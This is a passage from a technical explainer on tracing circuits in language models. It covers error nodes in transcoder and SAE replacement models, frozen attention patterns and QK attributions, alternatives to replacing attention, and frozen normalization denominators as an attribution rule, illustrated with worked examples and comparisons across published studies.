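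These averages also describe graphs too large to read. Before anyone studies a graph, software prunes it to the most influential nodes, and whatever it removes counts as error in the scores. On a prompt about a made-up acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (their default setting) and 0.58 with 27. Some of what is missing from a readable graph was therefore captured by the CLT but removed to make the graph readable.

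Ignoring signs also has a drawback. If one error node pushes a feature up and another pushes it down by the same amount, they have no net effect on it, but the scores count both as unexplained input. Ameisen and colleagues treat the scores as a guide for comparing methods and finding prompts on which their method does poorly, not as fundamental quantities to optimize.

### Noise or features not yet learned

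The scores measure how much influence comes from errors, not what the errors contain. If the errors were mostly noise, a graph would lose little by leaving them unexplained. If they were features that did not fit in the dictionary, a larger CLT would gradually turn error nodes into feature nodes. Ameisen and colleagues expect dictionary size to be part of the problem. However, most of the direct evidence comes from SAEs, whose error is the part of a vector that the SAE fails to rebuild from that same vector. None of the experiments below used a CLT.

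SAE errors do not behave like random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark cite an experiment in which replacing a model's true activation vector with an SAE's reconstruction harmed its predictions more than a random change of the same size. This may not mean that SAEs lose something especially important, because the gap disappeared in follow-up work, which they also cite, when the random change was along the difference between two real activation vectors. Models are plausibly more sensitive to changes in directions in which their activations vary. SAE errors lie partly in those directions, but they seem to do no more harm there than other changes of the same size.

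Engels and colleagues then tested whether the errors are predictable. They ran Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on ordinary text, recorded about 247,000 activation vectors, and fitted a linear map from each vector to the error an SAE makes on it. On vectors held out from the fit, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. Predictions of only the error's squared length explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that length. Large and small SAEs also had their largest errors on the same tokens. An SAE therefore seems to miss whole groups of directions consistently. Shrinkage, the tendency of SAE reconstructions to be too short, may explain part of this pattern but not all of it, because the predicted errors pointed in rather different directions from the original vectors.

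Each error can therefore be divided into a part that the linear map predicts and a remainder. In the middle layers studied, with the number of active features held roughly fixed, larger SAEs reduced the predictable part while the remainder stayed about the same size. One would expect this if the features still to be learned were mostly in the predictable part. In a test of this explanation, a new SAE trained on the predictable part of one SAE's error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the remainder. The features learned from the predictable part were also about five percentage points easier to interpret. Both differences are modest, but they are consistent with the explanation.

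The remainder still affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues restored one part of the error at a time, each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. If the remainder consists of nonlinear functions of features, as they suspect, a larger dictionary might never capture it. In that case, attribution graphs would still contain some error nodes however large the cross-layer transcoder became.

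It is unclear how far this applies to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT predicts an MLP's output from its input, so a linearly predictable error would mean that the CLT misses a linear part of what the MLP does. Skip connections add a linear part, but they did not improve replacement scores on GPT-2. Removing the predictable part of an error may therefore improve a graph less than the size of that part suggests.

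Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the errors of one SAE from the outputs of SAEs earlier in the model, and explained between 6% and 10% of the error. In principle, an error node could therefore be given a few incoming edges, which they suggest may already help with circuit analysis, though most of the error would still have no known source.

### Whether error nodes carry steps of a computation

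A missing feature could also matter because a later feature depends on it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary report from the research program AI Safety Camp, examines this possibility in circuits like those Marks and colleagues traced. Gemma 2 2B has to choose a verb form after a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls" rather than the nearer "assistants". Separate SAEs are used for the model's residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs.

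The project replaced the values of error nodes with their averages over the dataset, which removes whatever is specific to a sentence. Doing this to the errors of the residual stream SAEs damaged the circuit's performance much more than doing it to the errors of the MLP and attention SAEs. This is somewhat reassuring for local replacement models, whose errors are all in MLP outputs. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a residual stream SAE has to reconstruct everything that earlier layers have written, and its error affects all of that information at once.

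The project's hypothesis is that error nodes contain intermediate steps in the computation of later features. It draws on the idea of cross-layer superposition, in which a model builds up a feature over several layers. The unfinished feature may not match anything in an SAE's dictionary, so it ends up in the error. This should happen less with a CLT, because one of its features can write to several MLP outputs. But a CLT would still miss any unfinished feature that its dictionary does not cover.

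A reader of the results offered a more mundane explanation. Without its error, a reconstruction may be so unlike normal activations that later layers fail to process it. Restoring the error would then repair the model even if the error contained no useful information. The reader suggested testing the linearly predictable part of the error and the remainder separately, as Engels and colleagues had done. But when the project inserted the error nodes' values from a sentence that called for the other verb form, this shifted the model toward that form, which is hard to explain this way. The errors therefore seem to contain information about the sentence. The reader agreed that this result weakened the objection but thought that both effects might be present.

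The project also found that the usual score for such circuits, the circuit's performance divided by the full model's, becomes unstable on sentences where the model's confidence is low. When the project kept only the 16,433 confident cases out of 50,538, the average score of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. On these sentences the circuit worked well about half the time and failed almost completely the rest. An average can therefore hide that a circuit misses something essential on many prompts, even when it includes error nodes.

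### Circuits of neurons, which leave no error

Error terms exist only because a trained dictionary replaces part of the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this replacement may be unnecessary. They trace circuits directly through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, so there is no reconstruction error to correct.

The attribution method for neuron circuits freezes attention patterns and normalization denominators, as a local replacement model does, but it must also handle the neurons' own nonlinearity. Llama's activation function, SiLU, multiplies its input x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1, and the method holds that factor at its recorded value. At x = 2, for example, σ is 0.88, so the method treats the function as 0.88 times x, although its true slope at that point is 1.09. Llama's MLPs also multiply two numbers that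 both depend on the residual stream, and the method gives each number half of the credit for the product. With these rules, the contributions add up to the total. Neuron circuits avoid reconstruction error, but they bring back some of the ambiguity of attribution through nonlinear steps, because splitting the credit in half is a convention.

On the subject–verb agreement tasks of Marks and colleagues, a circuit of about 200 neurons kept nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form when all other neurons were fixed at their average activations. When only the circuit's neurons were fixed at their averages instead, the preference nearly vanished. The circuit was about as small as circuits of SAE features for the same tasks, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes.

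The result seems to conflict with earlier comparisons, in which neurons needed far larger circuits than features did. Arora and colleagues attribute most of the difference to what counted as a neuron. Earlier work used the entries of the MLP's output vector, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues use the activations before that matrix, where the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Freezing the nonlinear parts instead of averaging slopes over several points closed the rest of the gap.

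They also repeated Anthropic's CLT case study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found groups of neurons for Dallas, Texas, capitals and saying "Austin", much like the groups of CLT features in Anthropic's study. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

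Ameisen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about neurons, after both CLTs and PLTs did much better than neurons on every measure in their evaluations. But they had set all neuron activations below a cutoff to zero, because strongly active neurons are easier to interpret. This removed part of the MLPs' output, so their neuron graphs had errors too. Arora and colleagues object that the obvious comparison, with the same tracing method and all the neurons left in, is missing. Their own work does not include it either. They compare neurons with SAEs on the same model, but they compare neurons with a CLT only by repeating case studies on a different model.

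For now, neurons clearly take less compute and memory to use than transcoder features, because there is no dictionary to train or store. They are also exact without error terms, so a neuron graph's completeness score would always be 1, whether or not anyone understands the graph. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The other 234 also contribute to the answer. Until someone interprets them, they explain little more than error nodes would, but they don't lower the completeness score as error nodes do.

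## Frozen attention patterns and what they leave unexplained

Transcoders and error terms replace the MLPs, while each attention head keeps the attention pattern recorded on the prompt. Freezing these patterns makes the heads linear, but the graph then omits every effect that other parts of the model have on which positions a head attends to.

### One head with fixed weights

Suppose a head at the third token of a prompt reads from the first three positions with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its output is

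```
0.7 · W_O v(1)  +  0.2 · W_O v(2)  +  0.1 · W_O v(3),     with  v(j) = W_V x(j)
```

Here v(j) is the value vector of position j. In the original model, doubling x(1) doubles v(1) but also changes all three weights, because the softmax computes them from the same stream vectors. With the weights frozen, doubling x(1) doubles the first term and does nothing else. If x(1) is a sum of what ten features wrote, the first term is a sum of ten parts, one per feature. (This also requires freezing the normalization denominator in front of the head.)

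A path through several heads is then a product of constants. If a head in a later layer reads the third position from the fifth with weight 0.5, the vector d that a feature wrote at position 1 arrives at position 5 as

```
0.5 · 0.7 · (W_O W_V of the later head) · (W_O W_V of the earlier head) · d
```

An edge's weight is the sum over all such paths. Ameisen and colleagues compute it without listing the paths. They run a backward pass through the original model from the target feature, treating the MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators as constants (a "stop-gradient"). The resulting derivative equals the sum over all paths.

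### What the full gradient would include

An ordinary derivative would also count the effect of the stream on the attention weights. Let p(j) be how strongly W_O v(j) points along the direction that some later feature reads, and suppose these numbers are 3, 1 and 0 for the three positions. The head then adds

```
S  =  0.7 · 3  +  0.2 · 1  +  0.1 · 0  =  2.3
```

to the feature's preactivation. With frozen weights, S can change only if a p(j) changes. In the original model it also depends on the scores from which the softmax computes the weights. Each score is a dot product between a query vector at the reading position and a key vector at the position it reads from. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which describes an attribution method that follows both the query and the key route, starts from the derivative of the softmax. Its formula for the effect of one score simplifies to

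```
slope of S with respect to the score of position j  =  A(j) · ( p(j) − S )
```

In the example, the slopes of S with respect to the three scores are 0.49, −0.26 and −0.23. Raising a position's score increases S only if that position has a value above the current average, because any weight it gains comes from the other positions.

These slopes are correct for tiny changes but can be far off for large ones. If the first score rises by 4, its slope gives S = 2.3 + 4 · 0.49 = 4.26. But S is a weighted average of 3, 1 and 0, so it cannot exceed 3, and the softmax actually gives 2.98. Contributions that included such slopes would generally not add up to the feature's preactivation, whereas contributions computed with frozen attention do.

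With attention frozen, the graph answers a narrower question, describing exactly what each source contributed given where every head attended. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which freezes attention in the same way in a version of Google's Gemma 3 that handles images, calls the result "a complete additive explanation". The contributions do add up to the full sum, but the explanation leaves out why each head attended where it did.

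For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG", the graph of Ameisen and colleagues shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" but hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing attention patterns, in which case the method cannot capture its effect.

### Aunt Sally and the end of the war

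Ameisen and colleagues picked case studies in which the attention patterns were not the interesting part. They also found many prompts where freezing the patterns made the graphs "essentially useless", and published two of these examples.

The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Its graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" token to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote it. So the model predicts "Sally" because the name appears earlier in the prompt, which a reader could have guessed without the graph.

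The frozen patterns don't explain why the heads read from "Sally" rather than from "visiting" or "sad". Researchers had already explained this for small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the token after it, so the "Sally" position carries a record that "Aunt" came before. An induction head in the second layer, working at the second "Aunt", matches its own token against these records and reads from "Sally". Freezing attention hides both steps, because they determine where the heads read. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a regression here, since older methods had explained the simpler case.

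The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the prompt ends with an opening bracket for the answer. The model answers "B". According to the graph, the main causes are a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", the "B" token and a feature that promotes saying "B". The graph doesn't show how the model picked 1945. If the model had wrongly chosen C, a graph of the same form with C in place of B would presumably have explained that answer equally well.

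Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that are active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features affected the model's output. They conjectured that attention heads at the end of the prompt attend to a "correct answer" feature and copy the letter stored near it, but they could not test the attention step with their graphs. They also mention that the model might instead tag "B" and "1945" with a shared label and use that label to find the letter.

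Researchers already know a mechanism for induction, so they can use it to fill in what the graph leaves out. The multiple-choice case is more worrying because a researcher who didn't already suspect an attention circuit could mistake the graph for an explanation.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Four months later, much of the same team published a reply to the problem. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, leave the softmax aside and explain the scores that go into it. A score is

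```
s  =  x(q) · W_QK · x(k)
```

where x(q) is the stream vector at the reading position (the query side), x(k) is the one at the position it reads from (the key side), and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. A constant scaling factor doesn't matter here. The expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either vector as long as the other stays fixed.

Now write each stream vector as a sum of active features, a bias and an error. If query-side feature i has activation a_i and direction f_i, and key-side feature j has activation b_j and direction g_j, multiplying out gives

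```
s  =  sum over i, j of  a_i · b_j · ( f_i · W_QK · g_j )   +   terms that involve a bias or an error
```

Kamath and colleagues call this a QK attribution. The terms add up to the score exactly, and each belongs to a pair. For example, a query feature with activation 2 and a key feature with activation 3 contribute 3 to the score if the number in brackets is 0.5. Removing either feature removes all 3, so dividing the 3 between them would be arbitrary, and the method leaves it assigned to the pair.

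The number in brackets depends only on the features' directions and the head's weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses it to describe which pairs of features a head could respond to on any text, apart from an approximation for normalization. The activations then determine which pairs matter on a given prompt, as they do for the fixed weights between transcoder features.

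Ameisen and colleagues had foreseen this solution but worried about the number of terms. With 100 active features on each side, plus a bias and an error, one head has 102 · 102 = 10,404 terms for a single pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms and read the largest first. They can also add up all the terms of one feature.

An exact sum can still depend on how one divides the residual stream. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits scores into contributions from a few low-dimensional subspaces and measures what they leave unexplained. If two of the subspaces overlap, the method attributes the shared part to whichever one it removes first. Many models also use rotary embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on the token's position. The matrix in the formula then differs from one pair of positions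 to the next, and part of the score reflects distance rather than any feature.

### The same prompts with the scores explained

For the second "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carried the "Sally" information. Two heuristics drove these heads' attention scores, one favoring names in general and the other favoring names of aunts and uncles. For the earlier step, from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", the relevant heads paired a query-side "first name" feature with a key-side feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

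This has the same two steps as the mechanism known from small models, but it matches categories instead of exact tokens. Both kinds of matching occur in a variation of the prompt where the aunt is "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text breaks off after the second "Mary". A "Mary" feature pairs with a feature for the token after "Mary", while aunt-or-uncle features on both sides pair with one another. The cross terms between the two pairs are weak, so the pairs contribute separately to attention to the same position.

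To test the explanation, the researchers reduced the aunt-or-uncle features of the "Sally" token, but only inside the QK circuits of the heads involved. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for the ones that stop reading from "Sally". The explanation is still incomplete because it ignores position, and proximity should also matter if a text mentions several aunts.

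For the World War II question, the heads responsible attended to correct answers by default because of the query-side bias paired with "correct answer" features. This tendency grew stronger when query-side features indicated that a multiple-choice answer was due. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to A or C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism, supporting the part of the conjecture about attention.

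It is only partly clear how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The "correct answer" features received input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for the end of World War II in the question, but error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens. QK attributions traced the explanation one step further back, and the gap that remains is in a more informative place.

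Later work gives reason for caution about calling these "answer selection" heads. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one of them on ordinary text and found that none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as the speaker in a dialogue. Their best guess is that this is a single behavior, though they say they aren't fully convinced.

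Another head connects the two tokens of a split year, such as 1 and 776. The attributions suggested a simple pairing of the two tokens that should work for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested all of these years, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that the attributions had not shown. A list of feature pairs can therefore account for an attention score on one prompt and still poorly predict what the head will do on another.

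### Competition between positions

An attention weight depends on all the scores. With two positions, a score of 4 gets a weight of 0.95 if the other score is 1, and 0.27 if the other is 5. The QK attribution for the score of 4 would be the same in both cases.

Some large terms may have no effect on the attention pattern, because softmax weights stay the same when every score rises by the same amount. A query feature paired with the key-side bias adds the same number at every position, apart from normalization, so it could be at the top of the list without affecting the pattern. The query-side bias in the World War II example can affect the pattern because it is paired with a feature that only some positions have.

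Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method gives the terms for every position, including negative terms, so a researcher can compare the attributions for option B with those for A and C. But the researcher has to compare them by hand, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important cases in which a feature keeps a head from attending to a position. This is manageable on a prompt with three options, but with thousands of earlier tokens it would be much harder to know which ones to compare.

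### Which head carried an edge

QK attributions explain the scores of a particular head, so a researcher first has to know which heads carried an edge. A standard attribution graph doesn't show this, because each edge is a sum over all heads. Kamath and colleagues studied a yes-or-no question that shows what information can be lost in that sum.

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. A feature for plausible properties of things was active before the "Yes", and a feature for discordant statements was active before the "No". Both features received strong input from the "banana" token, much of it from generic noun features, and the differences between their inputs didn't explain the different outcomes.

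Different groups of attention heads carried the edge for "yellow" and the edge for "red". A "yellow" feature on the query side and a "banana" feature on the key side raised the scores of the first group and lowered those of the second, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. Boosting one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature on the query side was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's color and then compare, but they found no clear evidence of that. The heads seem to check directly whether the two concepts fit together.

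Finding the heads behind an edge is difficult because information can pass through several of them in a row. At each layer, it can go through any one head or stay in the residual stream. If two features are ten layers apart and each layer has 12 heads, there are 13^10, or about 138 billion, possible routes, not counting different token positions. The backward pass computes the sum of the routes' contributions with little compute, but it doesn't give each route's contribution. Cross-layer transcoders don't help, because information still travels from a decoder vector to an encoder vector through the same kind of routes.

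Kamath and colleagues therefore tried putting three kinds of checkpoint between the layers. A checkpoint is a set of feature nodes where every path must end and a new edge must begin, so no edge can pass through more than one head in sequence.

One option was the multi-token transcoder, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe in more detail in *Progress on Attention*. Each of its features switches on at one token, and a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns moves the feature's activation to other tokens, where a decoder writes the result. Another option was to train SAEs on the output of every attention layer and add their features to a graph of transcoder features. Jermyn and colleagues had found such graphs moderately useful, but less than they expected, because one could often guess the added features from the graph without them. The third option was to train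 SAEs on the whole residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighboring layers.

Error nodes dominated the graphs built with multi-token transcoders and those built with attention-output SAEs. Both methods approximate what one layer adds to the residual stream, and what they miss stays in the stream. A feature in layer 20 can therefore receive input from the attention and MLP errors of every earlier layer. Kamath and colleagues instead chose SAEs on the residual stream, which approximate the whole vector anew at each layer, so a feature receives error only from the layer just before its own.

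Every edge between neighboring layers is then the sum of a part that came through the MLP, a part that stayed in the residual stream and a part that came through attention. For a source feature s at position p_s and a target feature t at position p_t, the attention part is

```
sum over heads h of   a_s · a_t · ( v_t · O_h V_h · v_s ) · A_h(p_s, p_t)
```

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the two features, v_s and v_t are their directions, O_h V_h is the head's OV circuit, and A_h(p_s, p_t) is the frozen weight with which position p_t attends to p_s. Each term of the sum is a head loading, which is one head's contribution to the edge. Several heads in the same layer can contribute to the same edge, but chains of heads cannot.

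This solution explains attention better, but it explains MLPs worse because the path through them is no longer linear. An original MLP lies between any two layers of SAE features, so the method must again estimate effects from slopes, which may hold only for the prompt being studied. Strictly speaking, such a graph no longer describes a local replacement model, because nothing has replaced the MLPs.

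### Fewer heads to search through

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) keeps the transcoder graph and measures how much a given head contributes to an edge. It computes the edge once as usual and once with all paths through that head blocked, and the difference is the head's score. This avoids having to list the paths, but scores can overlap when a path passes through more than one head. For example, if an edge of 1.0 consists of 0.6 that passes through head A and then head B, and 0.4 that passes through B alone, A scores 0.6 and B scores 1.0.

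In an ordinary model this still leaves too many heads to study, so they trained GPT-2 further, with a penalty on the number of connections between tokens and a limit on how much its predictions could worsen. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and the model used only 0.22% of its possible attention connections. They then trained cross-layer transcoders on both the original and the sparse model. Accounting for 90% of the attention effects behind an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads.

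On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the connection from "large" to "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. The key vectors of those heads depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large", which agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for a similar prompt in French. Scoring the heads for one graph took minutes instead of hours.

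The sparse model is a different model from the original, and nearly equal loss doesn't imply that it reaches its answers in the same way. A penalty that removes over 99% of the connections probably changes some of the mechanisms. The approach therefore makes more sense for someone who can deploy the sparse model than for someone who needs to understand an existing one. Draye and colleagues tested the graphs only on GPT-2, because training a cross-layer transcoder for their larger model was too expensive.

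### Replacing the heads

The more ambitious idea is to replace attention with interpretable features, as transcoders do for MLPs. The case for this depends on attention superposition, the hypothesis that a single behavior can be spread over several heads while each head takes part in several behaviors. The scores of one head would then mix unrelated reasons for attending to a token. Jermyn and colleagues found support for this when they restricted each feature of a multi-token transcoder to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features looked less interpretable.

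Their own attempt at a replacement, a wide attention layer with many simple heads, produced some interpretable heads but had training problems they could not solve. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) got further in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* with a module called Lorsa, which learns to predict an attention layer's output from the same input. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads of a layer, and only the 64 most active ones write to the residual stream at each token. A Lorsa head's output at a token is a single number times a fixed vector, so the head can be used as a node in a graph, much like a transcoder feature.

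He and colleagues compared Lorsa heads with SAE features using automatically written descriptions. Of 24 comparisons across layers, Lorsa did better in 6, worse in 3 and about equally well in 15. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B is given "36+62=", and three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

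About a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to behavior spread over several original heads, which again fits the superposition hypothesis. But the QK circuits, which determine where a head reads, have been harder to simplify. Accuracy dropped markedly when He and colleagues gave these circuits fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, so they kept the full number and let groups of 64 Lorsa heads share a QK circuit. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from one-dimensional pairs of query and key features, but they could not match the patterns well with few active features, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Determining where to read may involve more dimensions than the information a head moves.

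OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone can now generate graphs from such models online for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The attention nodes come with lists of the query and key features that contributed most to their scores.

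These graphs show what information moved and why the Lorsa heads moved it, but the original model may have moved it for different reasons. Lorsa learns to match the output of an attention layer, and He and colleagues report that its QK circuits are not just copies of the original ones. This mismatch cannot occur with frozen attention patterns, because they come from the original model.

### Tracing attention in the original model

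*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits without replacing any part of the model. Its method, ACC++, starts from one head reading from one position. It splits the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side, and divides the residual stream into the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. Each of these parts, along each direction, is a candidate cause of the head's attention to that position. The method removes candidates, starting with the most influential, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the procedure for the heads they came from.

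Unlike QK attributions, ACC++ accounts for competition in the softmax. It ranks candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight and recomputes the weight after every removal. A candidate that raises all scores equally is given no credit, because it leaves the weight unchanged. The ranking uses slopes averaged along a path, so it depends on a conventional choice of path, but the recomputed weight does not.

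On a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, the average circuit for Gemma 2 2B had 87 nodes and 215 edges. An earlier version of the method, which used a linear approximation of the softmax, needed 688 nodes and 7,086 edges. Franco and colleagues also changed how they define candidates, so the new treatment of the softmax may account for only part of the reduction.

They then had a language model describe each edge and tested whether the descriptions picked out the right passages better than chance. They did for 63% of the edges in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three. These circuits treat each MLP as a single node, so they don't show the computation inside it that transcoder features are meant to break down.

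## Frozen normalization denominators

Once transcoders have replaced the MLPs and the attention patterns are frozen, normalization is the only nonlinear step left between features. A typical transformer normalizes the residual stream before each attention block, before each MLP and once more before the unembedding, so a 12-layer model has 25 normalization steps at each token.

### One nonlinear part in each formula

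LayerNorm takes a vector x and computes

```
y_i  =  g_i · ( x_i − mean(x) ) / sqrt( Var(x) + ε )  +  b_i
```

RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the bias:

```
y_i  =  g_i · x_i / sqrt( mean(x²) + ε )
```

The mean and variance are taken over the entries of the vector at one token position, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gains g_i and biases b_i are the same for every prompt. Subtracting the mean is linear because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one can center each contribution to the stream separately and then add the results. Only the denominator, the square root, is nonlinear in x.

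Let σ be the value of the denominator on the chosen prompt. If x is a sum of contributions c_1, c_2 and so on, then

```
y  =  (1/σ) · G C c_1  +  (1/σ) · G C c_2  +  ...  +  b
```

Here C is the matrix that subtracts the mean, and G multiplies each entry by its gain. With σ held constant, each contribution passes through without affecting the others. The total exactly equals the true output because σ is the value the original model computed for this x.

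Every path in an attribution graph therefore includes constant factors that Ameisen and colleagues omit from their path formula for brevity. Each attention head on the path contributes a factor of 1/σ, and the point where the target feature reads usually contributes one more. For example, the Qwen-3 transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* read the MLP's input after normalization. If σ is 2 before a path's only head and 4 before the target feature, the vector arrives at one eighth of the size it would otherwise have.

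### What the ordinary derivative gives

Without the gains and ε, RMSNorm divides x by its length ‖x‖ and multiplies the result by a fixed number. It is enough to study x/‖x‖, whose derivative is the matrix

```
(1/‖x‖) · ( I − x̂ x̂ᵀ ),     with  x̂ = x/‖x‖
```

The part in brackets removes a vector's component along x. It does so because lengthening x without changing its direction leaves x/‖x‖ unchanged, so the derivative along x is zero.

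Suppose one feature writes (3, 0) to the residual stream and another writes (0, 4). The stream is then (3, 4), its length is 5, and dividing by that length gives the normalized vector (0.6, 0.8). A later feature with encoder vector (1, 1) has a preactivation of 1.4. With the denominator frozen at 5, the first feature contributes 0.6 and the second 0.8.

Multiplying slope by value gives 0.096 and −0.096 instead. These sum to zero, as they would for any stream and any encoder vector, because the contributions sum to x and the derivative maps x to zero. The table also includes two methods that recompute the stream's length each time.

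| Method | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen denominator | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Slope times value | 0.096 | −0.096 | 0 |
| Remove one feature and recompute | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average over both orders of adding them | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The first two rows are related by a simple formula. If h is the preactivation, a contribution c has

```
slope times value  =  frozen contribution  −  h · (x · c)/‖x‖²
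```

The last fraction is the share of the stream's length that c accounts for, here 0.36 for the first feature and 0.64 for the second. The ordinary derivative subtracts an amount proportional to this share from each contribution. In a real model with thousands of contributions, this amount can be small for the important ones. A feature that supplies 20% of a preactivation but only 1% of the stream's length gets 20% under the frozen rule and 19% under the ordinary derivative. But the subtracted amounts still add up to the whole preactivation, so contributions calculated from the ordinary derivative sum to zero and cannot explain where the preactivation came from.

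### An attribution rule, not an approximation

Freezing the denominator of x/‖x‖ preserves the function's value at the original x but changes its slope there. If every entry of x grows by 10%, the frozen output also grows by 10%, although the true output does not change. Frozen denominators can therefore give the wrong size for a perturbation's effect. A first-order Taylor approximation would match both the value and the slope, so comparing a local replacement model to one is inexact in this respect.

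Freezing is better described as a rule for dividing credit. It is not the only reasonable rule whose contributions add up to the output. Averaging over orders also gives a total of 1.4 but divides it differently. But the frozen rule is linear. If a researcher splits a feature's output vector into two parts, their contributions add up to the feature's original contribution, and no other feature's contribution changes. Averaging over orders generally lacks this property. Freezing also needs only one backward pass per target, however many features there are. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the edges of its graphs as exact, conditional on the attention patterns and normalization denominators.

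### Origins in relevance propagation

The same rule appeared earlier in work on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that start from a network's output and distribute it backward, layer by layer, over the inputs. Many of these methods aim for conservation, which means that the scores at each layer add up to the same total. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, examined whether slope-times-value scores are conserved in transformers. For LayerNorm they proved that

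```
sum of scores before  =  ( 1 − Var(x)/(Var(x) + ε) ) · sum of scores after
```

With a variance of 1 and ε at 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 gets through. They call this a "relevance collapse". They fix it by treating the denominator as a constant when computing the derivative, which takes only one extra stop-gradient call in code. They treat attention weights the same way. Ameisen and colleagues apply these same stop-gradients to normalization and attention.

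Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on nine classification datasets, most of them text. They started from an empty input, added words or other input elements in order of their scores, and measured how quickly the model became confident in the correct class. Higher results are better, and the maximum is 1. On a set of movie reviews, ordinary slope-times-value scores reached 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing only the denominators raised it to 0.907, and freezing both gave 0.908. Freezing the denominators improved the result on all nine datasets, always by more than freezing the attention weights did. This is good evidence for the rule, but the test concerns the ranking of input elements in fairly small classifiers, so it does not show that the sizes of edges between internal features are right.

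*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea inside language models. It compares its estimates with activation patching, which replaces one component's output with its output on a different prompt, runs the rest of the model and records the change. Activation patching is accurate but slow, so researchers often estimate the change from slopes. RelP replaces the ordinary slopes with LRP rules, including one that freezes the normalization denominator. The test used 100 pairs of sentences such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", with the two names swapped in the second sentence of each pair. The table shows how well each estimate correlated with activation patching.

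| Model | Residual stream, slopes | Residual stream, RelP | MLP outputs, slopes | MLP outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
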